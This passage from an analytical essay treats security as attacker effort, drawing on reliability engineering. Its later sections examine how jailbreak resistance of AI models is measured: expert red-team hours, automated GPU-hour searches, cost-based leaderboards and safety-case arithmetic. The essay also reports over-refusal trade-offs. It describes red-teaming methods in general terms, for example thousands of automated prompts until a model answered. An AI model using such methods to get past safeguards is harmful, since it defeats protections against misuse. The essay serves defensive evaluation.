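Test attackers also have different motives from real ones. The students in the pilot had nothing to fear from being caught, and most lost interest after one or two successes. Reliability engineers face a similar problem because their tests must reflect real use, so they record how customers use a product and choose test inputs to match. Security researchers cannot easily do the same, because attackers who give up rarely leave a record of what they tried or how long they spent.

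A partial answer is to have the same testers attack two systems and publish only the ratio of the times they need. If a team needs 40 hours to breach the old version of a program and 160 hours to breach the new one, real attackers may also need about four times as long, even if neither figure is right for them. The ratio is misleading if the new version only blocks the testers' favourite method. It is still a more modest claim than an absolute figure, and a second team could check it.

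#### Owners and researchers with little reason to help

Real breaches could supply the missing data, but the Auckland researchers found that the owners of the data are reluctant to share them. According to Miani and colleagues, many organisations believe that revealing security data could harm their business even if the data are anonymous. A customer whose fuel pump fails will want to tell the manufacturer in order to get a new one, whereas a company that reports a breach may lose customers and gain nothing.

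Researchers also had little incentive to test their ideas more rigorously. Another of Shostack's commenters said he had asked many researchers in universities and industry why they did not. They admitted the weakness, but some said they had to use a method their field already accepted or simplify the model until they could solve it, and others left the testing to somebody else. People in industry thought testing academic theories was a waste of time. The commenter also thought the few million being spent worldwide was too little to support the right teams.

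This is one person's recollection in a blog comment, but published work shows the same habits, such as the constant success rates that the Toulouse group chose partly for convenience. Verendel proposed remedies that don't require a new theory, namely shared data sets, stricter validation requirements and more cooperation between research topics.

#### Breaches too rare to count

Littlewood and Strigini recognised that the breaches that matter most, such as the theft of a government's secrets or an attack on a power grid, are too rare to estimate a distribution from. Reliability engineers have the same problem with equipment that must almost never fail. Littlewood and colleagues suggested that existing work on estimating the reliability of a program that has never failed could be a model for a system that has never been breached.

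The simplest such estimate is the lowest mean effort to breach that is still plausible after a period of attack with no breaches. If the hazard is constant and the mean is $m$ hours, the chance of no breach in $n$ hours is $e^{-n/m}$, which falls to about 5% when $n$ is three times $m$. After 3,000 attacker-hours without a breach, an owner can claim with 95% confidence that the mean is at least 1,000 hours. To claim 100,000 hours, the owner would need 300,000 attacker-hours without a breach, or about 150 person-years.

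Engineers reach such totals for ordinary products by adding up the operating hours of many copies. For the most critical software, testing cannot support the figure they want, so they also rely on evidence about how the software was designed and built. The Orange Book took a similar approach to security, using evidence about a system's design and construction as well as testing.

The calculation is even less reliable for attacks. The confidence level is valid only if later hours test the system as severely as earlier ones, but testers who share a list of known methods soon stop learning anything new.

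### What records of real intrusions can show

Holm's study avoided most of the difficulties of small experiments because it covered intrusions by real attackers on more than 260,000 computers. He tested a Poisson process model, which assumes that intrusions arrive independently at a constant average rate. Under this model, the number of intrusions in a fixed period follows a Poisson distribution, and the times between them are exponentially distributed.

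Besides the Pareto result for the time to the first intrusion, Holm found that the log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of large values, fitted both the number of intrusions and the time between them significantly better. Suppose a group of machines averages one intrusion each over three years. Under the Poisson model, 37% of the machines would have no intrusions and 2% would have four or more. But if nine machines in ten average 0.2 intrusions and the tenth averages 8.2, the overall average is still one, yet 74% would have none and nearly 10% would have four or more. An owner who relied on the Poisson model would spread spending too thinly across the machines, most of which do not need it.

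Many models assumed by default that detected intrusions follow a Poisson process in calendar time. Holm's result is strong evidence against that default, and it supports Verendel's complaint about assumptions borrowed from other fields.

Holm's records were detections of malicious software, which are not evidence about attacker effort because a program that spreads by itself may take its author almost no extra work for each additional machine. Some machines may also have had many intrusions because their users opened more attachments, regardless of the attackers' effort. A machine with a poor detector will also look safer than an identical one with a good detector, and the time between two detections may differ from the time between the intrusions.

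Miani and colleagues used a count of detected attacks as their example of a clearly defined measure, but warned that a clear definition does not guarantee that the count reflects the attacks an organisation actually faces. A larger sample does not solve this problem. A study of 260 machines that recorded attackers' hours would give better evidence of effort to breach than Holm's data from 260,000 machines.

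### No common scale for effort

Another obstacle, which money would not remove, is that nobody has found a single scale for everything that counts as effort. The pilot could not add a student's hours to a machine's, and the Toulouse weights were arbitrary. Evaluators' points avoid this problem by relying on judgement, and bounty prices by relying on a market.

Reliability engineers also convert between scales. They test electronic parts at high temperature to make them fail sooner, then use a formula to convert hours in the oven into hours of normal use. They can check the formula by testing at several temperatures, much as Olovsson and colleagues hoped to check an effort measure on several systems.

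Heating a part in an oven speeds up a process already going on inside it, so the same formula may apply to thousands of similar parts. But an expert may succeed because she knows something a beginner would never work out. Converting her hours into beginner hours is likely to fail in that case, because no number of beginner hours would equal one of hers, and so there may be no general conversion rate.

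Researchers can still count the hours worked by attackers with stated skills and tools, and publish a separate figure for each kind of attacker. But a system then no longer has a single effort figure, and its owner has to know which kind of attacker to worry about.

### Attackers invent and owners repair

A reliability figure holds for a fixed usage profile, but attackers keep changing their behavior. Deswarte and Kaâniche cited figures from the Honeynet Project, which runs networks of decoy computers, showing that attack activity grew by 100% to 900% from 2000 to 2001.

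New attack methods are an objection to effort-based models because they change the security function, whereas growth in the number of attacks only adds effort.

Engineers can adjust a failure estimate when use changes, as long as they know the kinds of input involved. For example, a program might fail on 1% of unusual requests and 0.1% of ordinary ones. If unusual requests make up a tenth of the total, the overall failure rate is 0.19%. If they grow to half, the engineer can calculate the new rate, 0.55%, without running another test. But if attackers invent a method after the test, the analyst has no success rate for it and does not know how often they will use it.

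Littlewood and colleagues compared inventive attacks to unforeseen natural inputs. They suggested in a footnote that nature might even be the more surprising of the two, because people share much of their culture and so tend to think alike. This is fair for attackers who copy one another, but less convincing for a specialist who studies one system for months. She is looking for exactly the case its designers overlooked, whereas natural inputs would reach it only by chance.

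#### When the system changes

Repairs also make any estimate go out of date sooner. On a system that changed as often as the one in Toulouse, the results of a long trial would be outdated before the trial ended.

Software reliability researchers have long handled changing programs with reliability growth models, which use the lengthening gaps between failures to predict how reliable a program will be after further repairs. These models suit a program that changes mainly because somebody fixes the fault behind each failure. But a commercial program may gain features with every release, and the new code can introduce weaknesses that the earlier failure data don't reflect.

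Owners also remove weaknesses that nobody has exploited. An owner who learns that his system faces a known kind of attack may quickly install a defence he had thought too expensive. If this prevents the breach, the system has become more secure but nothing appears in the breach record. Littlewood and colleagues left such cases out of their models, and noted that the classical reliability models leave out the equivalent cases too.

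Faster testing would therefore solve part of the problem of change. If testers could measure effort in a day, they could repeat the measurement after every update, and the figure would describe the current system. The figure still would not account for attack methods invented later.

### One discovery, many breaches

The hardest objection to the theory is that attackers can reuse a discovery. A worn bearing in one pump does not affect other pumps, but someone who finds a weakness in a program has found it in every copy. Littlewood and colleagues recognised that later breaches of a system may take little effort after the first, and that an attacker could sell what she had learned. But their security function describes a single system, and the next breach of that system may depend on work done on another copy.

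The effort needed for a first breach can be almost irrelevant when an attacker can reuse the weakness. If a weakness takes 1,000 hours to find and six minutes to use, an attacker who breaches 10,000 computers spends 2,000 hours in total, or twelve minutes per computer. A tester working on any one of them might have correctly reported that a breach takes 1,000 hours. Automation lowers the time per computer further. In the honeypot statistics that Deswarte and Kaâniche quoted, the fastest automated compromise took 92 seconds and the fastest manual one fifteen minutes. Both times exclude the work of finding the weakness or writing the program.

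Sharing also changes which effort an owner has to count. Imagine that a hundred companies use the same program, that each faces ten hours of attack a year, and that finding a weakness takes 1,000 hours on average at a constant hazard. A company that considers only its own attackers will put its chance of an unbreached year at

$$e^{-10/1000} \approx 0.99$$

But attackers spend 1,000 hours a year on the program as a whole, and the chance that none of them finds a weakness is

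$$e^{-1000/1000} \approx 0.37$$

If every discovery spreads immediately and every attacker uses it, the company's chance is close to 37%. If the maker learns of each discovery and repairs all the copies before it spreads, the chance is close to 99%. The chance depends on how fast discoveries spread among attackers and how fast the maker repairs the copies, and testing the program cannot measure either.

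Reliability engineers call a related problem common-cause failure. Three backup pumps in the same basement do not fail independently if a flood can reach all of them. Engineers estimate separately how often such shared causes occur, and reduce the risk by putting the pumps in different places or buying them from different makers. Organisations can similarly use different software on different systems, so that one newly found weakness does not expose them all. Unlike floods, however, attacks on a weakness become more frequent after one succeeds, because success attracts more attackers.

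The theory can account for reuse by keeping two effort figures, one for finding a weakness in a product and another for using it against a particular installation. Defenders can reuse discoveries too, since one repair can protect every customer who installs it. Using two figures gives up the idea that a single number describes an installation's resistance to attack. It also requires an estimate of all the effort attackers spend on the product worldwide, which is even harder to get than an estimate of the effort they spend on one owner's system.

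### Whether anyone could refute an effort figure

Some critics doubt that security claims can be tested at all. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, pointed out that observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure. He concluded that nobody can refute a claim that a precaution is necessary for security, because that would require showing that a system without it is secure.

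The argument is correct for "secure" as a yes-or-no property, but an effort figure can be tested. For example, an owner might claim that his system has a constant hazard and takes 1,000 attacker-hours to breach on average. If that were true, the chance of three independent attackers each getting in within fifty hours would be about one in 8,600, so hardly anyone would still believe him if it happened. A claim that a precaution doubles the effort can also be tested, by timing attackers with and without it.

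Even so, some of Herley's asymmetry remains. Quick breaches are strong evidence against a high effort estimate, but a test with no breaches supports one only for the methods the testers tried. Reliability testing cannot show that a program has no faults either, so engineers settle for a failure rate under stated conditions.

Mathematical proof has not solved this problem. In *Guarantees in Security*, Böhme (2024) observed that provable security has not stopped attackers from finding flaws, and set out a theory of what fundamentally prevents reliable statements about a system's security. An effort figure at least allows for the possibility of a breach from the start.

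A commenter on Verendel's survey, named Cormac, wanted researchers to ask constantly what experiment would refute a hypothesis. He wrote that without such an experiment, the question of quantified security would "just meander forever". But the field has not agreed on what a good test would be. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot (2017) found general support for making security research more scientific, but little clarity about what "scientific" means in this field and no consensus on what a science of security should look like.

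### Measuring something narrower

Shostack thought Verendel's hypothesis, that numbers can correctly represent security, was too broad to be useful. He compared security with health. Doctors measure many aspects of a person's health and find the results useful, even though nobody can correctly represent health with numbers. He also thought a measure could improve practice without being correct.

The survey by Miani and colleagues gives this some support. Most of the 57 papers they classified tried to measure something general and complicated, such as the security of a network or a whole organisation. Attempts at validation were more common in papers that measured something specific. This does not prove that the broad measures were wrong, but it is much easier to see how to check the narrow ones. Researchers can time testers as they try to take control of one version of one server, but there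 is no similar trial for the security of a bank.

The drawback of a figure for one server is that the bank's directors are worried about the whole bank. Combining the figures for its servers, employees and suppliers into one number brings back the assumptions about independence that Verendel criticised, and the Chalmers trial on a PC network had already shown that a strong server helps little when the machines connected to it are weak. Even a correct total might not lead to good decisions. In *Some Problems in Quantified Security*, Verendel studied two kinds of security decision and warned that relying on risk figures could cause problems, because people do not always handle numbers rationally. A narrow figure avoids some of these difficulties because it covers only that server, but the directors still have to judge how much the server matters.

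## How attacker effort against AI safeguards is measured

AI developers and government testers now publish a narrow measure of this kind, the effort it took to get past one model's safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, run separate programs called classifiers that watch conversations and block harmful answers, and suspend suspicious accounts. A method that gets past these measures is called a jailbreak. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on its flagship model, OpenAI wrote that some jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type. It aims to make an attacker spend "considerable time and effort" to discover them, which applies the goal of the 1993 proposal to a new kind of system.

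### What counts as success

Testers mostly look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many harmful requests. OpenAI's reasoning about biological weapons explains why. It expects that a malicious user would need repeated help tailored to each laboratory problem, so it worries less about one answer that slips past one layer of defence. If a project needs fifty harmful answers and each takes a separate half-hour attack, the total is 25 hours. A universal jailbreak that takes seven hours to develop and a minute to apply to each request brings the total below eight hours.

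Testers define "universal" jailbreaks differently, so two of them could report different hours for the same work. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) from the UK government's AI Security Institute, a universal jailbreak works across a range of malicious requests to a given model. The Institute looks for ones that extract answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as biology. If an attack has an independent 80% chance of success on each of ten requests, it has a 68% chance of working on at least eight, which is enough for FAR.AI, but only an 11% chance of working on all ten.

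Someone also has to decide whether a single answer is harmful enough to count. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's paper on classifiers that guard a model in real time, describes a grader that checks whether an answer covers enough topics from a list of what a comprehensive answer should include. The grader also considers technical depth and whether the answer offers concrete steps. If the list has ten topics, an answer that covers six meets a threshold of five but not one of eight. Raising the threshold would therefore make the same safeguards look stronger.

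OpenAI's outside testers of Astra first assessed how much prohibited behaviour a jailbreak made possible, and then how much it reduced the model's ability. The second step matters because a jailbreak that makes the model much less capable is of little use to an attacker.

These definitions leave out users who don't need a jailbreak. OpenAI's threat model includes people who split a harmful job into steps that are each permissible and spread the steps over several sessions or accounts. The hours needed to find a universal jailbreak don't measure how hard it is to do this.

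### Hours of expert work

The AI Security Institute's figures come closest to an effort to breach. Its staff pose as attackers, with the cooperation of the companies, and it reports how long an expert needed to develop a universal jailbreak. By December 2025 they had found one in every system they had tested. The Institute published four comparisons:

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
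| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Two recent models from different companies, biological misuse | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| One model, other misuse against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| A model with public weights against a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can remove its refusal training and switch off any classifiers with little effort, and the developer can't repair that copy. The other differences mostly reflect how much a company has invested in its defences and where it uses them. Some classifiers guard against only one kind of misuse, so a model can be well protected against questions about pathogens and poorly protected against everything else. A single effort figure for the whole model would therefore be meaningless.

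More capable models were not much harder to attack. The Institute compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them, and the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in attack success.

The Institute's own summary emphasizes the fortyfold increase in six months in the first row of the table, but the two times behind it measure different kinds of work, as in the standard and innovative phases of the student experiments. For the older system, the ten minutes covered finding and applying a weakness that was already public. For the newer one, the seven hours included inventing a new attack. If whoever discovered the public weakness had spent three hours on it, the total work for the two systems would differ by a factor of about two. Ten minutes is still the right figure for an attacker who arrives after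 publication, and the comparison shows that the known attacks no longer worked on the newer system. The attack on the older system got harmful answers to 98% of requests, and the attack on the newer one to 89%.

#### Six hours on GPT-5.5

More recently, OpenAI reported in its 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier model than Astra, that the Institute had developed a universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests in six hours of expert red-teaming. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks that the model carries out over many steps. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the version it provided prevented the Institute from checking the final ones. The six-hour figure therefore applies only to the earlier safeguards, and there is no such figure for the final ones.

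The six-hour result does not mean that safeguards had weakened since the seven-hour result, because one test concerned cyberattacks and the other biology, which companies defend most heavily.

The attackers had also gained experience. OpenAI noted that private firms that test its models at successive launches become familiar with its policies and refine their methods, and the same is presumably true of the Institute's staff. If so, they would break an unchanged system a little faster each time, and a steady six hours over several generations would suggest that the safeguards had improved. The Institute expected a novice to take far longer than its experts.

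#### Who the experts are and what they count

*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, describes the work of the Institute's red team, led by Xander Davies. Four experts asked a chatbot about a biological weapon, and when it refused, they used their own program to send it thousands of automated prompts until it answered. The article also mentions a test of OpenAI's newest chatbot, probably the one on GPT-5.5, that took about six hours.

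The Institute reports only expert time, which can differ greatly from machine time, as with the students' password guessing. Experts who report six hours could have spent all six at the keyboard, or they could also have left a program running overnight. The hours may also leave out the days the team spent writing that program, which it can reuse on the next model. An outsider who has to write her own would need longer.

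Timing stops when the team succeeds, which gives one observation for each system and no measure of variation. The Institute's figures therefore show whether an expert team can get through in an afternoon, but not how likely a second team would be to do the same.

### Computer time and outside firms

OpenAI also reports the effort of its own automated searches. It spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, the generation before Astra. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip, measured here in equivalents of Nvidia's A100, so the search would have taken a single A100 about 80 years. For Astra, OpenAI estimated that one measured portion of the work took 200,000 GPU-hours.

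Astra's lower figure leaves out the other portions and counts only the computing used by the model under attack, not by the models that devised the attacks. It therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI searched less. OpenAI also said that its newer automated attackers find more in the same computing time.

Even a complete total of GPU-hours would measure how much OpenAI searched, not how hard a jailbreak is to find. A search of 700,000 GPU-hours averages one jailbreak per 10,000 hours if it finds seventy, but one per 100,000 if it finds seven. OpenAI wrote that its searches on Astra found further jailbreaks, which it then took steps to block, but it did not give the number. The searchers could also read the model's reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, so an outsider would probably need more computing time to find the same weaknesses.

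One of OpenAI's measurements has almost the same form as the security function. An automated attacker gets $n$ attempts, adapts to the model's replies, and wins if any attempt succeeds. OpenAI plots the defender's success rate against $n$, which is $R(e)$ with attempts as the unit of effort. The shape of such a curve is more informative than any single score. For example, if attempts were independent, a model that resists 99% of them would withstand all of a hundred attempts only 37% of the time.

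The test is limited because OpenAI ran it on the model without the classifiers that guard it in use, and because the attackers were programs. However, these attackers had not been used to train the model; otherwise, the curve might only show that the model had learned to recognise the attackers it was trained against.

Four private firms also tried to jailbreak Astra, using both people and automated methods. OpenAI gave them "grey-box" access, so they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, whereas an ordinary customer sees only that it failed. None found a jailbreak that met the criteria, but OpenAI did not state how many hours they had worked. The result therefore doesn't set even a lower limit on the effort needed.

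OpenAI stated that the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards blocked every verified severe jailbreak from its outside cyber campaigns. This shows that the repairs worked, but the next attacker will look for a jailbreak that those campaigns did not find.

#### Other ways in

A breach may also take a route that the testers never tried. OpenAI offers approved security specialists Daybreak Blue, a version of Astra with looser restrictions. On one set of tasks that involved writing a program to prove that a weakness is exploitable, the ordinary version completed 2.4% and Daybreak Blue completed 92%. An attacker who took over a specialist's account would get Daybreak Blue, however many hours of testing the ordinary version had withstood. OpenAI lists compromised accounts among the threats it plans for and requires extra account security from Daybreak Blue users.

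A developer can also raise the effort needed to breach a model by making it refuse more requests, including legitimate ones. In SecureBio's tests of biological safeguards, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had designated for refusal, up from 66.2% for its predecessor. But it also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99%. An effort figure is easier to interpret alongside the share of harmless requests allowed, since a model that refused everything would never be breached.

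### The price of a search

FAR.AI measured effort in dollars. For *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it collected more than sixty publicly documented jailbreak techniques and built tools to combine them. It then ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four leading models, which gives every model the same amount of attack. The results were:

| Model | Cost of finding a universal jailbreak | Found by random attacks | Found by expert-guided attacks |
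|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | About $58 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | About $278 | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Above $14,200 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Above $14,200 | 0 | 0 |

These are the clearest comparative figures so far, because the attackers, methods and definition of success were the same for every model. If each jailbreak corresponds to one attack, about 6% of random attacks and 77% of expert-guided attacks on Grok succeeded, a ratio of twelve. On Gemini the shares were about 2% and 46%, a ratio of 26. This ratio was about twice as large on Gemini as on Grok, so no single conversion factor between skilled and unskilled attempts would have been right for both models.

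The prices leave out much of the work. Since $58 might buy an hour of an expert's time, it can hardly cover building the tools, let alone inventing the sixty techniques. It is closer to the cost of one more search by someone who already has the tools.

Unlike the other two figures, the $14,200 is a lower limit that depends on how much searching FAR.AI did. Further unsuccessful searching would raise it, even though the models would be no stronger. The often-quoted "hundredfold" gap is between this limit and the price for Grok. The gap for Gemini is about fiftyfold, and the true gaps could be much larger.

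FAR.AI described its attacks as basic and its results as a floor. Its *Minimal Standard for Safeguards*, published on the same day, lists attacks that any leading model should withstand. A model that fails can be broken with known techniques that other developers already block, while one that passes may still be broken by a new one. The standard resembles a Common Criteria class in this respect.

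Test results for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on which layer the testers attacked. When OpenAI tried a fixed set of hostile prompts about high-risk biology on the bare model, it refused only 5.8%, compared with 97.3% for Astra. The low score was unsurprising because OpenAI had chosen prompts that defeated its earlier models. Yet none of FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks produced a universal jailbreak of Sol, presumably because its classifiers were on.

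### Pooled hours and bounties

The full title of Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* refers to thousands of hours of red-teaming. That is a total for many people, which is easy to confuse with the time one team took to succeed. Thousands of pooled hours and the Institute's seven hours could both describe the same system if most people in the pool were less skilled or gave up early.

Attacker effort is also harder to measure when testing covers several versions of a system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic et al., 2026), which describes Anthropic's later system, credits human red-teamers, with operational support from HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes. The UK Institute, its American counterpart CAISI, and FAR.AI also tested various versions of the system. Outside testers from three organisations are a good check on a developer's own team, but if the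 safeguards change between versions, hours spent attacking the first do not count fully as evidence about the last. Some old attacks may no longer work, and a new version can introduce new vulnerabilities.

Bounties are also used to test AI safeguards. The GPT-5.5 system card lists a bounty programme for biology, and the Institute mentions such programmes as one defence against attacks that spread on the internet. A reward attracts people no red team would think of hiring, and they work only as long as they think it worthwhile. The organisers know how much they paid, but they have to estimate the hours worked from participants' reports or conversation logs, and people who tried for an evening and gave up may leave little trace. An unclaimed reward is as hard to interpret as it is for ordinary software.

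### Comparing figures across companies

Units and definitions vary so much that a reader can't rank two companies by their own reports. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, concluded that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or how they compare across models. Comparability between companies is one of the principles behind its seven recommendations.

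AI companies have begun developing common rules for rating jailbreaks. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it was working with industry partners on a shared rating system. According to Business Standard's *Explained*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, has released the first version of a framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards. A severity rating helps a developer decide what to fix first. It would also help standardise how effort is reported, since a jailbreak that took six hours to find and opens every prohibited task is more serious than one that took as long and opens only two.

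### From effort to a decision to release

A developer has to use these figures to justify releasing a model or holding it back. It usually does this with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two kinds for misuse. An inability safety case is an argument that the model lacks the ability to help much with a dangerous project. Once that is no longer true, the developer needs a control safety case, an argument that its safeguards keep bad actors from using the model's dangerous abilities. Attacker effort matters only for control safety cases.

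The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles that together form a step-by-step plan for gathering the evidence. An accompanying post, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, argued that clear problem statements had driven progress in other areas of machine learning and should do the same for safeguards. A later post, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, discussed what developers should do with the results and introduced a worked example.

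The main claim of *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) is that a model with safeguards does not raise the risk of some large-scale harm above a threshold. The developer breaks this claim into smaller, testable ones, guided by an analysis of the likely attackers and by expert review. It then estimates how much misuse the safeguards deter, based partly on how much effort red-teamers needed to get past them.

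A simplified calculation, with invented numbers, shows how that could work. Suppose that 200 people a year would like a model's help with a large-scale attack, and that unrestricted help would raise each one's chance of success by 9 in 100,000. Without safeguards, the model would add 0.018 attacks a year on average. The developer has set a limit of 0.005. Its red team needs fifty hours to find a universal jailbreak, and experts judge that 10% of the 200 would persist that long and succeed. The added risk is then

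$$200 \times 0.10 \times 0.00009 = 0.0018$$

attacks a year, which is within the limit. If the red team had needed only six hours and the experts had put the share at 40%, the added risk would be 0.0072, and the developer could not justify the release on these grounds.

The calculation depends on the experts' 10% as much as on the red team's fifty hours, and the 10% is much harder to check. It describes how much effort malicious people would spend, which the 1993 proposal left out of its mathematics. Red-teaming can't measure this, and neither can surveys, because malicious people would lie. The number of would-be attackers and the value of the model's help are also matters of judgement. A developer that wanted to release its model could reach almost any answer by adjusting these estimates, so it matters that outside experts review the inputs as well as the arithmetic.

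The estimate also has to stay true after release. Suppose someone publishes a jailbreak that takes ten minutes to apply, and the share who succeed rises to 90%. The added risk then rises to an annual rate of 0.0162. If the developer notices and repairs the weakness within a month, the total for the year is about 0.003, which is within the limit. If it takes three months, the total is about 0.0054, which exceeds the limit.

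*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* therefore includes a reaction time, a conservative estimate of how long a developer needs to notice a rising risk and change the deployment before the risk crosses the threshold. The paper sets this at one month, an admittedly arbitrary figure. Developers can shorten it by continuing to attack their own models after release. OpenAI has said it does this and keeps a team ready at all hours to respond to new jailbreaks.

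The calculation leaves out the possibility that the other 180 people go to a different company. The leaderboard results suggest that this would often be easy, as FAR.AI pointed out, since two of the four models cost less than $300 to jailbreak. A developer can correctly conclude that its own model adds little risk even if most of the people it deters get help elsewhere. The Institute expects any given ability to become cheaper to reproduce and harder to keep behind safeguards over time. It sees strong defences on the most capable models as a way to delay wide access to a dangerous ability, giving governments and others time to prepare.

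## What test hours imply about a real attacker's cost

A developer may need to estimate attacker effort even when its testers find nothing, as happened when four outside firms tried to jailbreak GPT-6 Astra. If the developer knows how many hours the testers worked, it can at least set a lower bound on the effort a breach would take.

As with rare breaches of ordinary systems, if the hazard is constant, $T$ hours of testing without a breach show with 95% confidence that it is below about $3/T$ per hour. A hazard of $3/T$ would leave only an $e^{-3}$, or about 5%, chance of seeing no breach in that time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 hours without a breach, the upper limit on the hazard is about 0.3% per hour, which means a mean effort to breach of at least about 333 hours.

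A test that ends in a breach also leaves the mean time to breach very uncertain. The AI Security Institute's team took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. If the chance of success stays constant from hour to hour, that one result is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a mean anywhere between 1.6 and 237 hours.

### How the hazard's shape changes the answer

The 1,000 hours might come from 100 testers who each spent ten hours, but the developer may be worried about one attacker who will spend 100 hours. What the test implies about her depends on how the hazard changes between the tenth hour and the hundredth.

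A Weibull distribution, the kind that described the fuel pumps, can represent all three possibilities:

$$R(e) = \exp(-c\,e^k)$$

The hazard is constant if the shape $k$ is 1. If $k$ is 2, it rises in proportion to effort, as it might for an attacker who keeps learning. If $k$ is 0.5 it falls, as it might for one who runs out of ideas. Each tester fails with probability $\exp(-c\,10^k)$, so the chance that all 100 fail is that number to the hundredth power. Setting it to 5% gives the largest $c$ that the clean test allows:

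$$100\,c\,10^k = 3 \quad\text{so}\quad c = \frac{0.03}{10^k}$$

The attacker's chance of a breach within 100 hours is then at most

$$1 - \exp(-c\,100^k) = 1 - \exp(-0.03 \times 10^k)$$

If 100 testers each work for 10 hours and none succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on an attacker's chance of succeeding within 100 hours is 26% if the hazard is constant, 95% if it rises in proportion to time spent, and 9% if it falls as the inverse square root of that time. With the rising hazard, one attacker who works for 100 hours accumulates as much hazard as all the testers together, because $100^2 = 100 \times 10^2$, so the test puts almost no limit on her estimated chance of success.

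The same 1,000 hours would have meant something else if the developer had divided them differently. The table shows the highest chance of a breach by the 100-hour attacker that is consistent with a clean test:

| Testers | Falling hazard | Constant hazard | Rising hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 testers, 10 hours each | 9% | 26% | 95% |
| 10 testers, 100 hours each | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 tester, 1,000 hours | 61% | 26% | 3% |

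The shape doesn't matter in the middle row because the testers worked exactly as long as the attacker will. A developer worried about 100-hour attackers should therefore have some testers work for 100 hours, even if it can run only ten tests that long. The 100 short tests firmly support the claim that attackers who give up after ten hours have at most a 3% chance of success, whatever the shape.

Some hazards don't fit any of the three curves. For example, if nobody can breach the system without forty hours of study, the results of testers who spent ten hours each are no evidence about an attacker who spends 100 hours.

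The calculation also assumes that the testers are independent. If they fall into groups of five who all try the same things, the 100 people amount to 20 separate trials, and the limit under a constant hazard rises from 26% to 78%. A real attacker may also be better than the testers. If she can do in one hour what takes them two, the same limit rises from 26% to 45%.

### Why a long clean record supports only modest claims

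More testing helps less than one might hope, even if the hazard is constant and the tests match real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, worked out what an engineer should believe about a program that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. They took the Bayesian approach. For an engineer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that the program will survive another $t$ hours is

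$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

When $t$ equals $t_0$, this probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the engineer should expect an even chance of another 1,000 and a 10% chance of another 9,000.

Littlewood and Strigini were thinking of systems such as airliners, which are often required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. That requirement is reasonable, since it still leaves a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with about a 10% chance of one such failure over thirty years. But an engineer who starts with no opinion of a system's reliability and wants an even chance that it will run a billion hours without failing must first test it for that long, or about 114,000 years, without a failure.

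Someone with a strong prior belief can claim more, but the claim depends on that belief. Littlewood and Strigini considered an engineer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand. She essentially has to believe the median is a million hours before she starts testing.

A good record with earlier products might justify such a belief. If a development method has succeeded in all $n$ of its past uses, and the engineer had no opinion about it beforehand, her probability that it will succeed again is

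$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

Eight successes in eight trials give an estimated reliability of 90%, far too low for an airliner. Developers of AI safeguards can't claim even 90%, because by December 2025 the AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

Safeguards may not need such extreme figures. In the invented safety case, the developer could release its model even though it expected 10% of would-be attackers to get through. A few thousand hours of well-planned testing can support a claim of that size. For plants that need higher reliability, Littlewood and Strigini favoured designs that rely less on software. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time, no one could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate protection. An AI developer could similarly limit what it claims for its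 safeguards and rely on other barriers for the rest, such as controls on dangerous materials.

### Attempts as a clock

An hour is an odd unit for an automated attack, since a program may send ten prompts in an hour or ten thousand. The number of attempts may be a better measure. Counting attempts also lets a tester learn more from failure, because a model's answers vary at random and a prompt it refuses once may work on the five-hundredth try.

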